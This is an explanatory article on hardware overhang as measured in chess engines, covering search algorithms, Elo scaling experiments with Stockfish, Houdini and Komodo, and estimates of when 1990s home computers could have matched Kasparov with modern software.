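# Hardware overhang in game-playing AI: measuring how much old computers could have done with better programs

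## What hardware overhang means and how a chess engine uses computing power

Hardware overhang means that existing computers are fast enough to achieve some capability, but no one has yet written a program good enough to do it. Chess is a convenient place to look for such a gap because people have written chess programs since the 1950s and a single numerical scale describes how well each one plays. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave much the same reasons when he offered prizes for chess experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), though he noted that chess may not resemble future AI very closely.

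The best-known case starts with Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it was the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed its chess chips. *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine in which 30 processors controlled 480 of these chips. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million chess positions per second. Together they could in theory have searched about a billion per second, but in practice they sustained 200 million. A general-purpose processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

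*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the pseudonymous author hippke, estimated that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would play at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop chip from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke recalculated the date as 1997, when a common home computer had one 300 MHz Pentium II processor. By either estimate, an ordinary home computer could have matched Kasparov if anyone had known how to write the program.

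### Two meanings of one term

People who forecast AI often mean something else by hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, applies the term to a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software for one. Many copies of the first such system would then be running almost immediately. If the software came while the hardware to run it was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

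This usage is the older of the two. Anders Sandberg used the phrase that way in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk with Carl Shulman. They argued that if software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving past the point where it could run a human-level AI. As soon as the software arrives, the surplus hardware can run many copies of the AI, or fast or large ones. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call this surplus "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014).

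The chess experiments concern a different quantity. For hippke, a hardware overhang exists when enough compute is available but the algorithms are suboptimal. This definition compares what one machine does with what it could do with better algorithms, regardless of how many computers exist or how many copies of a program they could run.

The two ideas are related. If a new program does an old job with a hundredth of the computation, a computer that used to run one copy can run a hundred. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, moves from one idea to the other within a few sentences. But either can occur alone. Hardware may become plentiful before the software exists, however efficient that software turns out to be, and a chess program may waste most of a computer's power even if only one such computer exists. From here on, "hardware overhang" has hippke's meaning.

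*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a LessWrong post, recommends avoiding the phrase or defining it at each use. It reports that researchers use several definitions and that the author's friends gave differing answers when asked. A plurality of the friends thought it meant that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers that definition useless because very little hardware would be enough given arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only relative to some level of algorithmic progress.

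That objection partly applies to the chess version too. Nobody knows the best possible chess program for a 486, so nobody can measure the full gap between it and the programs of 1994. An experimenter can use a particular later program as a substitute for the best one. This gives a lower bound, because the old computer could have played at least as well as it does with that program, and someone may still find a better one.

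### How an engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, looks ahead at positions that might arise and estimates how good they are. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes looking ahead as a tree. The current position is the root, every legal move is a branch to a new position, and every reply branches again. Each position the engine visits is a node. A ply is a move by one player, so a move and the reply to it make two plies.

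Chess is far too large for an engine to follow every branch to the end of the game, where the rules alone would settle the result. The engine instead stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In a classical evaluation, programmers write this formula by hand, usually in hundredths of a pawn. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, gives typical values of 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The formula then adds or subtracts for factors such as advanced pawns, the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king.

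The engine uses a rule called minimax to pass these numbers back up the tree and choose a move. When it is the engine's turn, the value of a position is the highest value among the positions the engine can reach in one move. When it is the opponent's turn, the value is the lowest among the positions the opponent can reach, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the engine.

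Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. Evaluated from White's side, in pawns, the nine resulting positions come out like this:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

White plays A. The 8 after move C is tempting, but Black would never allow it.

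Plain minimax evaluates all nine positions, while alpha-beta pruning finds the same move by evaluating six. The engine first evaluates the three replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. The first reply to B gives 2. Black can therefore hold White to 2 after B, and White already has 3 from A, so the engine skips the other replies to B. After C, the first reply gives 6, so the engine checks the second, which gives 1, and then skips the third. Alpha is the score White has already secured, here 3. Beta is the corresponding limit for Black. In deeper trees, the engine also uses beta to skip lines so good for White that Black would not allow them.

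Hsu illustrates the principle with a move that leaves the queen where the opponent can take it. That capture is enough to refute the move, so the engine doesn't need to study the opponent's other options. It must still check every answer to the capture, in case losing the queen brings some compensation.

The saving depends heavily on the order in which the engine searches the moves. If the engine in the example had searched C first, then B, then A, it would have evaluated all nine positions and saved nothing. Much of chess programming therefore goes into guessing the best move before searching it. Engines search to depth one, then two, then three, and use the results of each search to order the moves for the next. They also keep a table in memory of positions they have already searched, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

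Because an engine searches in rounds, an experimenter can stop it after almost any amount of work, and it will have a move ready from the rounds so far. The same program can therefore play with a tenth of a second per move or with an hour, which makes the measurements possible.

### Why depth is expensive

If every position has b possible moves, a search of n plies ends in b^n positions. With ten moves per position, as in an example from Thompson and colleagues, four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to a million. Chess positions have more moves, typically 30 to 40 according to Regan. With 35 moves, four plies lead to about 1.5 million positions and six plies to about 1.8 billion.

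Alpha-beta pruning with good move ordering reduces b^n to roughly b^(n/2), because at every second level the engine needs only one refutation instead of every move. An extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35, instead of by 35 as in plain minimax. Hsu's figures for Deep Blue fit this, since four more plies increased the number of positions about a thousand times, and 6^4 is 1,296. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move. At 200 million per second, that takes 200 seconds, a little over the three minutes per move that tournament play allowed. The search reached a basic depth of about 12 plies, and about 40 in forcing lines.

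If each extra ply multiplies the work by 6, a computer a thousand times faster still gains not quite four plies. Later programmers reduced the multiplier by no longer guaranteeing that the engine examines every relevant line to full depth. With a technique called late move reductions, the engine searches the first few moves on its list to full depth and the rest less deeply, because a good ordering has probably put the best move near the top. Regan estimates that this can bring the multiplier below 2. With a multiplier of 2, the thousandfold faster computer gains ten plies. However, the engine will sometimes miss something that follows an unpromising move, so a ply of this kind of search adds less to its strength than a ply of the older kind.

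### The rating scale

To compare engines one needs a measure of strength that does not depend on how they work. Chess players use the Elo rating, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the average score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated d points below the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives this formula. For a rating difference of d = 100, 10^0.25 is about 1.78, so the weaker player's expected score is 0.36 points per game and the stronger player's is 0.64. For d = 400, the weaker player expects 1/11, or about 0.09, and the stronger 0.91. Equal players expect 0.5 each. An expected score differs from a probability of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A player who scores 64 points in 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72.

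The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its scale as arbitrary. By convention, a rating of 2,200 marks a master and a grandmaster needs 2,500. Kasparov's peak was 2,851. Engine ratings need more care because most engines play only other engines. The FAQ for Stockfish, the open-source engine in hippke's experiment, explains that a group of players needs an anchor, a player whose rating is taken as given, and that ratings from groups with different anchors cannot be compared. A claim that a program on a 486 would match Kasparov therefore depends on the anchor as well as on the games.

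### The overhang factor

Let one engine play at many different amounts of compute per move, rate each version, and plot the ratings against the compute. The result is the engine's strength curve. Compute usually goes on a logarithmic axis, where every step to the right multiplies it by the same number. Two engines give two curves, and there are two ways to measure the distance between them. The vertical distance is the gain in rating at equal compute. The horizontal distance shows how much more compute the old program needs for equal strength, and this is the overhang factor:

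overhang factor at rating R = compute the old program needs to reach R / compute the new program needs to reach R

Some invented numbers will show how it works. Let both programs run on the same computer, with these thinking times per move:

| Rating reached | Old program | New program | Overhang factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 10 |
| 2,500 | 100 seconds | 2 seconds | 50 |
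| 2,800 | 2,500 seconds | 10 seconds | 250 |

To reach a rating of 2,500, the old program needs 100 seconds and the new one needs 2, so the factor is 50. A computer 50 times slower could have reached 2,500 with the new program in the same 100 seconds.

The comparison uses time on one computer because programs do different amounts of work per node. According to Stockfish's documentation, a given version plays better when it searches more nodes per second, but one version can be faster than another without being stronger. Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions per second is therefore not a direct guide to how many positions a modern engine would need.

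A chess program that searches to a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange, just after a queen takes a defended pawn and just before the queen is lost. Quiescence search avoids this by following captures until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched a program without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four, whereas four more plies multiply it by up to a thousand. If the full thousand applies, quiescence search reduced the computation needed for that playing strength by a factor of perhaps 250 to 500. According to Hsu, more work on Deep Blue's software could also have made the system two to four times faster, but the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead.

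In the invented table the factor rises from 10 to 250, and real curves are likely to diverge in a similar way. If an old program's work grows sixfold with each ply and a new one's only doubles, the old program does 3^n times as much work at a depth of n plies, which is 81 times as much at four plies and 6,561 times as much at eight. These figures exaggerate the new program's advantage, because it searches each ply less thoroughly, but the advantage does grow with depth. An improvement that slows the growth of the tree saves little in a small search and a great deal in a large one, whereas one that only halves the work per position gives a factor of 2 at every strength.

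The curves should get closer together at the slow end because no algorithm can do much on a very slow machine, as hippke remarks about 386-generation computers, where the measured gap shrinks. The curves may even cross if the new program does slow calculations on each position that help only in a deep search.

At high ratings the factor may not exist. If the old program misjudges certain positions and deeper search does not correct the error, its curve flattens out below ratings that the new program reaches easily, and no amount of compute closes the gap. Regan recounts a dispute around 1990 over whether chess programs have such ceilings. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship play in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group, working on the predecessor of Deep Blue, projected that a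 basic search of 14 or 15 plies would reach a rating of 3,400. Regan places the outcome between the two forecasts. Hsu later wrote that the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed after Kasparov found and exploited Deep Blue's weaknesses in their first match in 1996, which partly supports Berliner's view.

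## Measuring how an engine's strength changes with computing power

An experimenter can find an engine's strength curve by making the engine play itself. One copy gets the full thinking time and the other gets half, and the score of the match gives the Elo difference between them. The half-time copy then plays a quarter-time copy, and so on. Adding up the differences gives every copy's rating relative to the top one, and if any one copy's actual rating is known, the experimenter can calculate the rest.

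The steps have to be small because a lopsided match gives little information about the size of the difference in strength. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke matched a recent version of Stockfish against Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower is expected to score about three points in 1,000 games, and a player rated 1,200 points lower about one. It is therefore hard to tell from a score of 1,000 to 0 which rating gap is closer to the true one.

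*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes the steps for Stockfish 8, starting from its known rating on CCRL, a widely used list of engine ratings. Stockfish 8 had 3,302 points there on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor at 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds per move. hippke estimated that the Athlon searched 777,000 nodes per second, so the rating corresponds to about 17.5 million nodes per move. A machine ten times as fast searches that many nodes in 2.24 seconds, which comes to 90 seconds for 40 moves. In the top match, one copy therefore had 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other had 45.

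Some experimenters limit the nodes per move instead of the time. This makes the result independent of the machine, but the engine can no longer save time on easy moves for hard ones.

### From a match score to a rating difference

Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, built a ladder of this second type for the engine Houdini 3. In one match, a copy with 4,096,000 nodes per move won 307 games, drew 607 and lost 85 against a copy with 2,048,000. Its score was 610.5 points from 999 games, or s = 0.611. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating difference:

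d = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)) = 400 × log10(0.611 / 0.389) ≈ 79

The statistical error depends on how much single games vary around the average. A win lies 0.389 above it, a draw 0.111 below and a loss 0.611 below, so the variance per game is

0.307 × 0.389² + 0.608 × 0.111² + 0.085 × 0.611² ≈ 0.086

The square root, 0.293, is the standard deviation of the score in a single game. Dividing it by the square root of 999 gives a standard error of 0.0093 in the average score. Near this score, 0.01 points per game corresponds to about 7.3 Elo, so the standard error is 6.8 Elo and the 95% margin is about 13 Elo either way. The next doubling in Laskos's ladder gave 78 Elo with a similar margin, so those two matches alone are not enough to determine whether the gain was still falling.

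As the differences along the ladder are added up, the error in the total grows, but more slowly than the total itself. If the errors in the matches are independent, the error in the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, so twelve matches that each have a margin of error of 13 points give a total with a margin of 45. Laskos played up to 5,000 games per match at the lower node counts, where games are quick. His twelve doublings add up to 1,998 points, with a margin of about 38.

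That margin accounts only for chance. If the method exaggerated every difference by a fifth, the total would be more than 300 points too high, and playing more games would not correct the error.

Direct matches between copies of an engine with very different amounts of thinking time can test whether the gains from successive doublings add up. *Experiments*, a collection of short articles on computer chess, reports such matches for Stockfish 9. Three successive doublings of time gained 109, 94 and 83 points, a total of 286, while a direct match with eight times as much time gave 253. For another engine, Dragon 2.5, *time odds matches* (2021) reports a total of 154 points from four doublings and about 185 from a direct match with sixteen times as much time. Adding up the gains from a few doublings seems to be accurate to within about 20%.

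### The measured curves

There are two sets of figures for Stockfish 8. The series behind hippke's 2020 post has fifteen ratings, from 3,407 down to 1,910. Compute halves at every step except the second, from 3,375 to 3,318, where it falls by a factor of four, so the whole series covers fifteen halvings. The 2021 post has a new table that starts at the CCRL anchor.

The two sets are probably not independent. hippke labels the 2020 compute figures as MIPS (millions of instructions per second), but from 17,476 down they are identical to the 2021 table's figures for thousands of nodes per move. The corresponding ratings differ by at most 45 points. The differences in the 2020 set also grow from 28 to 309 without any irregularity, which real matches would be unlikely to produce. The 2020 set looks like a smooth curve drawn through much the same results.

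The table shows the Elo gained from each doubling of computing power. The 2020 series is placed by its matching numbers. The Stockfish node counts are up to 7% higher than those in the first column.

| Nodes per move before doubling | Stockfish 8, 2021 table | Stockfish 8, 2020 series | Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | | | 303 |
| 4,000 | 335 | 309 | 280 |
| 8,000 | 201 | 251 | 237 |
| 16,000 | 277 | 201 | 208 |
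| 32,000 | 86 | 160 | 179 |
| 64,000 | 175 | 124 | 156 |
| 128,000 | 53 | 96 | 136 |
| 256,000 | 67 | 74 | 134 |
| 512,000 | 108 | 56 | 115 |
| 1,024,000 | 35 | 44 | 93 |
| 2,048,000 | 28 | 35 | 79 |
| 4,096,000 | 20 | 30 | 78 |
| 8,192,000 | 14 | 28 | |

Both engines gain about 300 points from a doubling at the slow end and far less at the fast end. The Houdini column is the better measurement. In the upper half of the ladder, hippke played only 100 games per match, so even if 80% were draws, the 14-point difference at the top has a margin of error of about 30 points. In the lower half, hippke played 1,000 games per match, which should keep chance errors below about 25 points, yet successive doublings still gave uneven gains of 86, 175 and 53 points. The short time limits may explain this. If hippke kept halving the time, these copies had between 1.4 and 0.02 seconds for 40 moves, and tiny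 delays would affect the results.

The fast end of the Stockfish 8 curve also looks too flat. From about 8 million nodes per move down to 64,000, Houdini loses 791 points and Stockfish 8 only 486. The next version, Stockfish 9, behaves more like Houdini. According to *Experiments*, it gained 83 points when its time for 40 moves rose from one minute to two, and about 45 when it rose from 20 minutes to 40, though the second figure is based on 100 games. This makes it less likely that Stockfish 8's curve is flat because developers had optimized Stockfish better for small amounts of hardware, a possibility that a reader raised with hippke. Draws may have hidden part of the difference in strength, because hippke's sample command supplies no opening positions, and two copies of a strong engine draw very often when they always start from the normal position.

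This matters for the overhang because hippke anchored the ratings at the highest computing power and worked down from there. If the first few halvings of computing power weaken Stockfish 8 by more than the table shows, every rating further down is too high.

### Older measurements

Ken Thompson ran the first experiments of this type in the late 1970s with Belle, a chess machine he had built. He played 20-game matches between versions of Belle whose searches differed by one ply. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. These scores correspond to differences of 241 and 168 Elo. With so few games, the standard error can be as large as 100 Elo.

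Thompson then ran matches between all pairs of search depths from four to nine plies. He estimated that each extra ply added about 250 rating points. Each ply took about 5.5 times as much work, so this comes to about 100 points per doubling of computing power. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 quotes this 1982 estimate. Thompson also found that the gains shrank once Belle's rating passed 2,000.

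Thompson and colleagues (a different Thompson) quote the Deep Blue team as planning on a gain of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which works out to about 60 points per doubling. This is lower than the Belle figure, as expected for a much faster machine, but it was a planning assumption for a different program.

None of this early work had enough games to prove that returns diminish. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz had the program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself, in seven matches of up to 3,000 games each, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. Heinz reported in 2000 that the results showed diminishing returns with 95% confidence. Haworth, in *Self-play*, recalculated the statistics and found the evidence somewhat stronger.

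### Elo and the logarithm of compute

*Measuring hardware overhang* states that Elo scales approximately with the square of compute. This is a mistake. If ratings rose with the square, twice the compute would give four times the rating, whereas in hippke's series one doubling takes Stockfish 8 from 2,831 to 2,955. The plot in the post has a logarithmic axis for compute, and a straight line on such a plot means a fixed number of points per doubling:

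R = a + b × log2(C)

Here R is the rating, C is the compute per move and b is the rating gain per doubling of compute. The formula fits the data well over a few doublings but not over the whole range, because b falls from about 300 to below 80.

Strength follows a power law in compute if it is measured on a different scale. Elo is logarithmic, since every 400 points of difference multiply the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. Statistical models of games often use Bradley-Terry strength, which is 10^(R/400) for a player rated R, so the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their expected scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that if a rating is linear in the logarithm of compute, this strength is a power of compute. The exponent is b/120, where b is the Elo gained per doubling of compute, because 120 points correspond to a strength ratio of two. Houdini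 gains 79 points per doubling, so its exponent is 0.66. A square law would require 240 points per doubling, which both engines gain only at around 10,000 nodes per move or fewer.

Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, guessed that the exponent is close to 1. John Kominek replied that no single number fits. In *The future of computer chess*, Kominek (2025) plotted the curves of five Stockfish versions at fixed node counts and found that they are S-shaped. At their steepest, the curves rose 100 points per doubling for Stockfish 1.31, 229 for Stockfish 11 and 319 for Stockfish 16. He suggested that researchers in the 1980s thought the relation was a straight line because their machines reached only the middle part of the curve.

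*Experiments* shows the bottom of the S. In it, copies of Stockfish 9 played each other with search depths one ply apart. Going from one ply to two gained 23 points, from eight to nine 254, and from 25 to 26 only about 30. The first gain was small because an engine with such a shallow search still looks very few moves ahead when its compute is doubled.

### Why the gains shrink

An experiment with the chess engine Komodo 9.3 measured how search depth and Elo changed with each doubling of the time control. The Chessprogramming wiki credits it to Andreas Strangmüller, who played 3,000 games per match without opening learning or endgame tables. *Doubling of time control*, his 2016 forum thread (fastgm), reports that every doubling added between 1.6 and 2 plies, as average depth rose from 15 to 30. The Elo gain per doubling nevertheless fell from 144 points to 51, because each extra ply added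 less strength, not because the engine gained less depth.

Extra plies probably add more strength at low depth because two plies are a proportionally larger addition to a six-ply search than to a twenty-ply one. In *Computer Chess Strength*, the veteran chess programmer Robert Hyatt blames the less thorough search of modern engines. That may explain why a ply is worth less to them than it was to Belle, but it cannot be the whole cause of diminishing returns, since Thompson saw them with Belle too.

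Draws matter more as computing power increases. In Laskos's ladder, the share of drawn games rose from 16% at the bottom to 64% at the top. Between the sixth doubling and the twelfth, the gain per doubling halved from 156 Elo points to 78, but the stronger copy's ratio of wins to losses fell only from 5.2 to 4.1. Ignoring draws, those ratios correspond to advantages of 287 and 247 Elo points. Most of the flattening in this range therefore comes from draws. In the first few doublings, the ratio of wins to losses also fell quickly while draws were still uncommon, so draws alone don't explain the flattening there.

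Draws should become more common as play approaches perfection, because chess is very probably a draw if neither side errs, and a game has a limited number of moves in which to err. Kominek estimates that when two engines together make about one mistake in 1,000 moves, nearly all their games end in draws. He argues that if games lasted a million moves, many more levels of strength would be possible above today's engines.

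The eleven engines in *time odds matches* fit this explanation. The figures are the Elo gained from each doubling, with the draw rate in the last match.

| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws, 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
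| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Fruit, the weakest of these four, gains over 100 points from every doubling, and its gains show no clear decline. At the same times per move, Stockfish 14 gains at most a third as much. The returns seem to depend more on how well the engine already plays than on how long it searches. However, Stockfish 14 uses a neural network to evaluate positions, so strength is not the only difference between the two engines.

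hippke offers a further explanation. Developers test every change in thousands of very fast games, while the best-known competitions use longer ones. Nobody tunes an engine for a few thousand nodes per move. This could make the curve steeper at the slow end, because the program plays worse there than it needs to. *Experiments* has some evidence for this. When ProDeo, a much weaker engine, played Stockfish 8 with both limited to four plies, ProDeo scored 92%. With both at twelve plies it scored 30%. Stockfish skips so much at low depth that it misses simple things. The test does not compare equal amounts of compute, though, since Stockfish also visits fewer nodes to reach the same depth.

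Tuning explains less at ordinary speeds. If the Stockfish developers had tuned the program closely to fast games, its improvements should be smaller in slower ones. They measured three successive upgrades, from version 7 to version 10, with 40,000 games each. In games of 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, the upgrades added 96, 58 and 71 points. In games six times as long, they added 100, 69 and 66.

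People have extended these curves to estimate the rating of perfect play. Laskos got about 4,870 on the CCRL scale from Houdini 3 and about 4,000 from Komodo 5. Kominek puts the limit near 4,000 with his own choice of starting positions. In 2020, in *Doubling of time control*, Laskos withdrew his general statements about such limits and about the Elo value of a doubling, since both depend on the openings, the opponents and the treatment of draws. He pointed out that a perfect player might rate below some imperfect engines because, although it would never lose, it might accept a draw where another engine would set traps for its opponent.

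### Whether the ratings mean the same thing elsewhere

Matches between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Both copies share the same evaluation and its errors, so the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds, and more. Against a different program, it can lose games because of evaluation errors that deeper search does not correct.

Laskos and Kaufman, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, avoided this problem in two ways. Laskos played Komodo 5 at several speeds against Houdini 3 at a fixed speed. Doubling Komodo's time from half a second per move gained 107 points, the next doubling 93 and the one after that 81. Kaufman used the public rating lists, which included 32-bit and 64-bit builds of the same Komodo versions. The 64-bit builds played the same chess almost exactly twice as fast, and were rated about 90 points higher in fast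 games and 71 higher in slow ones.

In Strangmüller's matches of Komodo 9.3 against itself, doublings at similar times per move gained roughly a fifth more than Laskos found in matches against Houdini. The versions and machines differ, so this is only a rough estimate of how much self-play exaggerates the gains. If the same exaggeration held for Stockfish 8, the slowest copy in hippke's 2021 table would rate about 2,140 instead of 1,903. This error would make the slow copies look too weak, whereas the error at the fast end of the ladder makes them look too strong.

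The same effect can inflate comparisons between versions. In the Stockfish developers' tournament among their own releases, version 14 finished 306 to 370 points above version 11, depending on the openings. On the mixed list used by *time odds matches*, the two are only about 200 points apart. The exaggeration varies, though. Between versions 7 and 9, the gain was 127 to 147 points in the developers' tournament and 131 on the CCRL list for fast games.

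Absolute ratings transfer even less well from one rating list to another. In July 2018, according to *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 had 3,491 points on CCRL's fast list, 3,381 on its slow one and 3,340 on a list from CEGT, another group that rates engines. Its lead over Houdini 6 varied much less, from 19 points to 37. Someone who anchors a ladder to one list and takes a human or historical rating from another can easily introduce an error of 100 points, which is equivalent to more than a doubling of compute at the fast end of the Houdini curve.

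Rankings can also change with the length of the games. Stockfish 9 was rated 5 points higher on CEGT's list for 40 moves in 20 minutes than on its list for 40 moves in 4 minutes, while Shredder 13 was rated 31 points lower and Alfil 15.4 was rated 122 points higher. Slow games are the better guide to tournament play, but they take a lot of computing time. The last match in Strangmüller's ladder, in which one side had a little under a minute per move and the other had half that, used more than 5,700 hours of thinking time.

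An experimenter can avoid some of the problems with Elo by giving the weaker program more time until the match is even. The Stockfish developers did this with versions 14 and 17. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, version 17 led by 72 Elo points with balanced openings and by 164 with openings that favour one side and so produce fewer draws. The rating gap therefore depended heavily on the openings, while the extra time needed to even the match varied less. In 10-second games, version 14 needed 5 to 6.5 times as much time to draw level with either set of openings. In 60-second games, it was still behind with eight times as much, and the developers estimate that it would need about sixteen times.

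## Running a modern engine at the speed of an old computer

The ladder for Stockfish 8 gives a rating for each number of nodes per move. To match a rating to a year, one also needs the time allowed per move and the number of nodes per second that a computer from that year could search. For the speeds, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses Stockfish benchmarks that hippke found online, for good processors that cost less than $1,000 in their day.

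| Processor | Year | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485,000 |

hippke lists these as Stockfish 8 speeds. However, the two oldest match figures from 2017 by hammerklavier, in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a forum thread, and hammerklavier could only get Stockfish 6 to run on such machines. The AMD chip has 16 cores, so its speed is not quite comparable with the others either. hippke expects the match between speeds and years to be off by "a factor of a few" for most years before 2021.

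Kasparov's level, 2,850, makes a good example. In the 2021 table, Stockfish 8 rates 2,802 with 68,300 nodes per move and 2,977 with 136,500. Kasparov's rating is 48 points into that step of 175 points, or 0.27 of a doubling, and 68,300 × 2^0.27 is about 83,000 nodes per move. Tournament play in 1997 allowed about three minutes per move, so the computer has to search

83,000 nodes / 180 seconds ≈ 460 nodes per second

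A 386 from 1989 is twice as fast as that.

This date is surprisingly early, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, the anchor rating comes from games with 22.5 seconds per move, and an old computer limited to that time would have to be eight times as fast. Second, Stockfish 8's rating seems to fall too slowly at the fast end of the ladder. If it lost as many points as Houdini 3 did each time the node count was halved, starting from 8.7 million nodes per move, it would need 374,000 nodes per move to play at Kasparov's level.

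| Assumed strength curve | Nodes per move for 2,850 | Speed needed at 180 seconds per move | Speed needed at 22.5 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 as measured | 83,000 | 460 | 3,700 |
| Stockfish 8 with Houdini's losses | 374,000 | 2,100 | 16,600 |

A 200 MHz Pentium would reach about 16,600 nodes per second, the highest of these speeds, if speed rose in proportion to the clock from the 75 MHz model. hippke considers a Pentium 200 a plausible home processor for 1997. So even on the least favourable assumptions, a home computer could have played at Kasparov's level by the year of the Deep Blue match, if engine and human ratings are comparable.

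### The 2020 experiment

For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke used a modern computer to play 10,000 games between Stockfish 8 and slower versions of itself, plus a series of older engines for calibration. hippke kept the memory constant and later gave the amount as 1 GB, far more than a home computer of the 1990s had.

The dates came from a different conversion than the one above. hippke used old benchmarks of Stockfish and other engines to convert engine speed into MIPS, then looked up when processors with that many MIPS came out. hippke estimated that the compute figures were off by perhaps 20%, and certainly less than 50%, and that the dates were off by up to two years.

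At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997, Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating of about 3,000. Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 MIPS, slightly below the 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz 486 from 1994.

MIPS are a poor guide to how fast a chess engine runs. In reply to a reader, hippke quoted Stockfish 9 at 5,626 nodes per second on a Pentium 150 (282 MIPS) and 14.4 million nodes per second on an AMD Ryzen 1800 (304,510 MIPS). That is about 20 nodes per million instructions on the Pentium and 47 on the Ryzen. Scaling a modern machine down by MIPS therefore makes the old one look more than twice as fast as it was, which makes the estimated date a year or two too early.

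The 486 result still holds up reasonably well. hammerklavier ran Stockfish 6 on an AMD 5x86, a fast 486-type chip, and got 1,400 to 2,000 nodes per second at 133 MHz. Scaled to 100 MHz, that is 1,050 to 1,500 nodes per second, or 190,000 to 270,000 in three minutes. The 2021 table gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 3,000 or slightly more at that node count. With Houdini's steeper losses, the rating would be between 2,700 and 2,800. Kasparov's rating is in the middle of the range covered by the two estimates.

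### Three years or ten

hippke's graph has the year on one axis and the rating on the other. It shows Stockfish 8 on the hardware of each year, the best home computer programs of each year, and markers for Deep Blue and the human champions. The Stockfish curve reaches Kasparov's level in 1994. Deep Blue beat him in 1997, which gives a lead of three years.

Deep Blue was a supercomputer, though, and the Stockfish curve is for home computers. Ordinary programs on ordinary PCs took much longer to reach Kasparov's level. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has tested programs on the hardware of the day since 1984, and on its list Shredder 9 passed human level in 2005, running on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. The gap between the Stockfish curve and these programs is the "ten-year" overhang. It measures what software alone added better than the comparison with Deep Blue does, because the programs ran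 on the same kind of machine.

hippke's 2020 post gave the largest gap as slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. A year later, hippke described the gap in the old graph as more like 15 years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, ten years correspond to a factor of 100 and 15 years to a factor of 1,000, so the estimate in orders of magnitude fits either reading.

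### What the 2021 reproduction changed

In 2021 hippke replaced MIPS with measured Stockfish speeds, which should be more accurate because they include the effects of memory and processor design. hippke also published the command for running the matches so that others could repeat them. In the new graph, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level in 1997 instead of 1994. PC engines reach that level around 2006, so the gap is again about ten years.

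The 1997 date is hard to reconcile with the published numbers. Stockfish 8 needs 83,000 nodes per move, which at 22.5 seconds per move is 3,700 nodes per second, a speed between the 386 of 1989 and the Pentium of 1995. hippke may have confused nodes per move with nodes per second. hippke's graph uses about 200,000 nodes per second for 2000 and 100 million for 2022. A straight line through these points on a logarithmic scale, extended back to 1997, gives about 86,000 nodes per second, which is close to the 83,000 nodes per move that Stockfish 8 needs. If so, the calculation gave the old computer one second per move instead of 22.5, and the date should be earlier.

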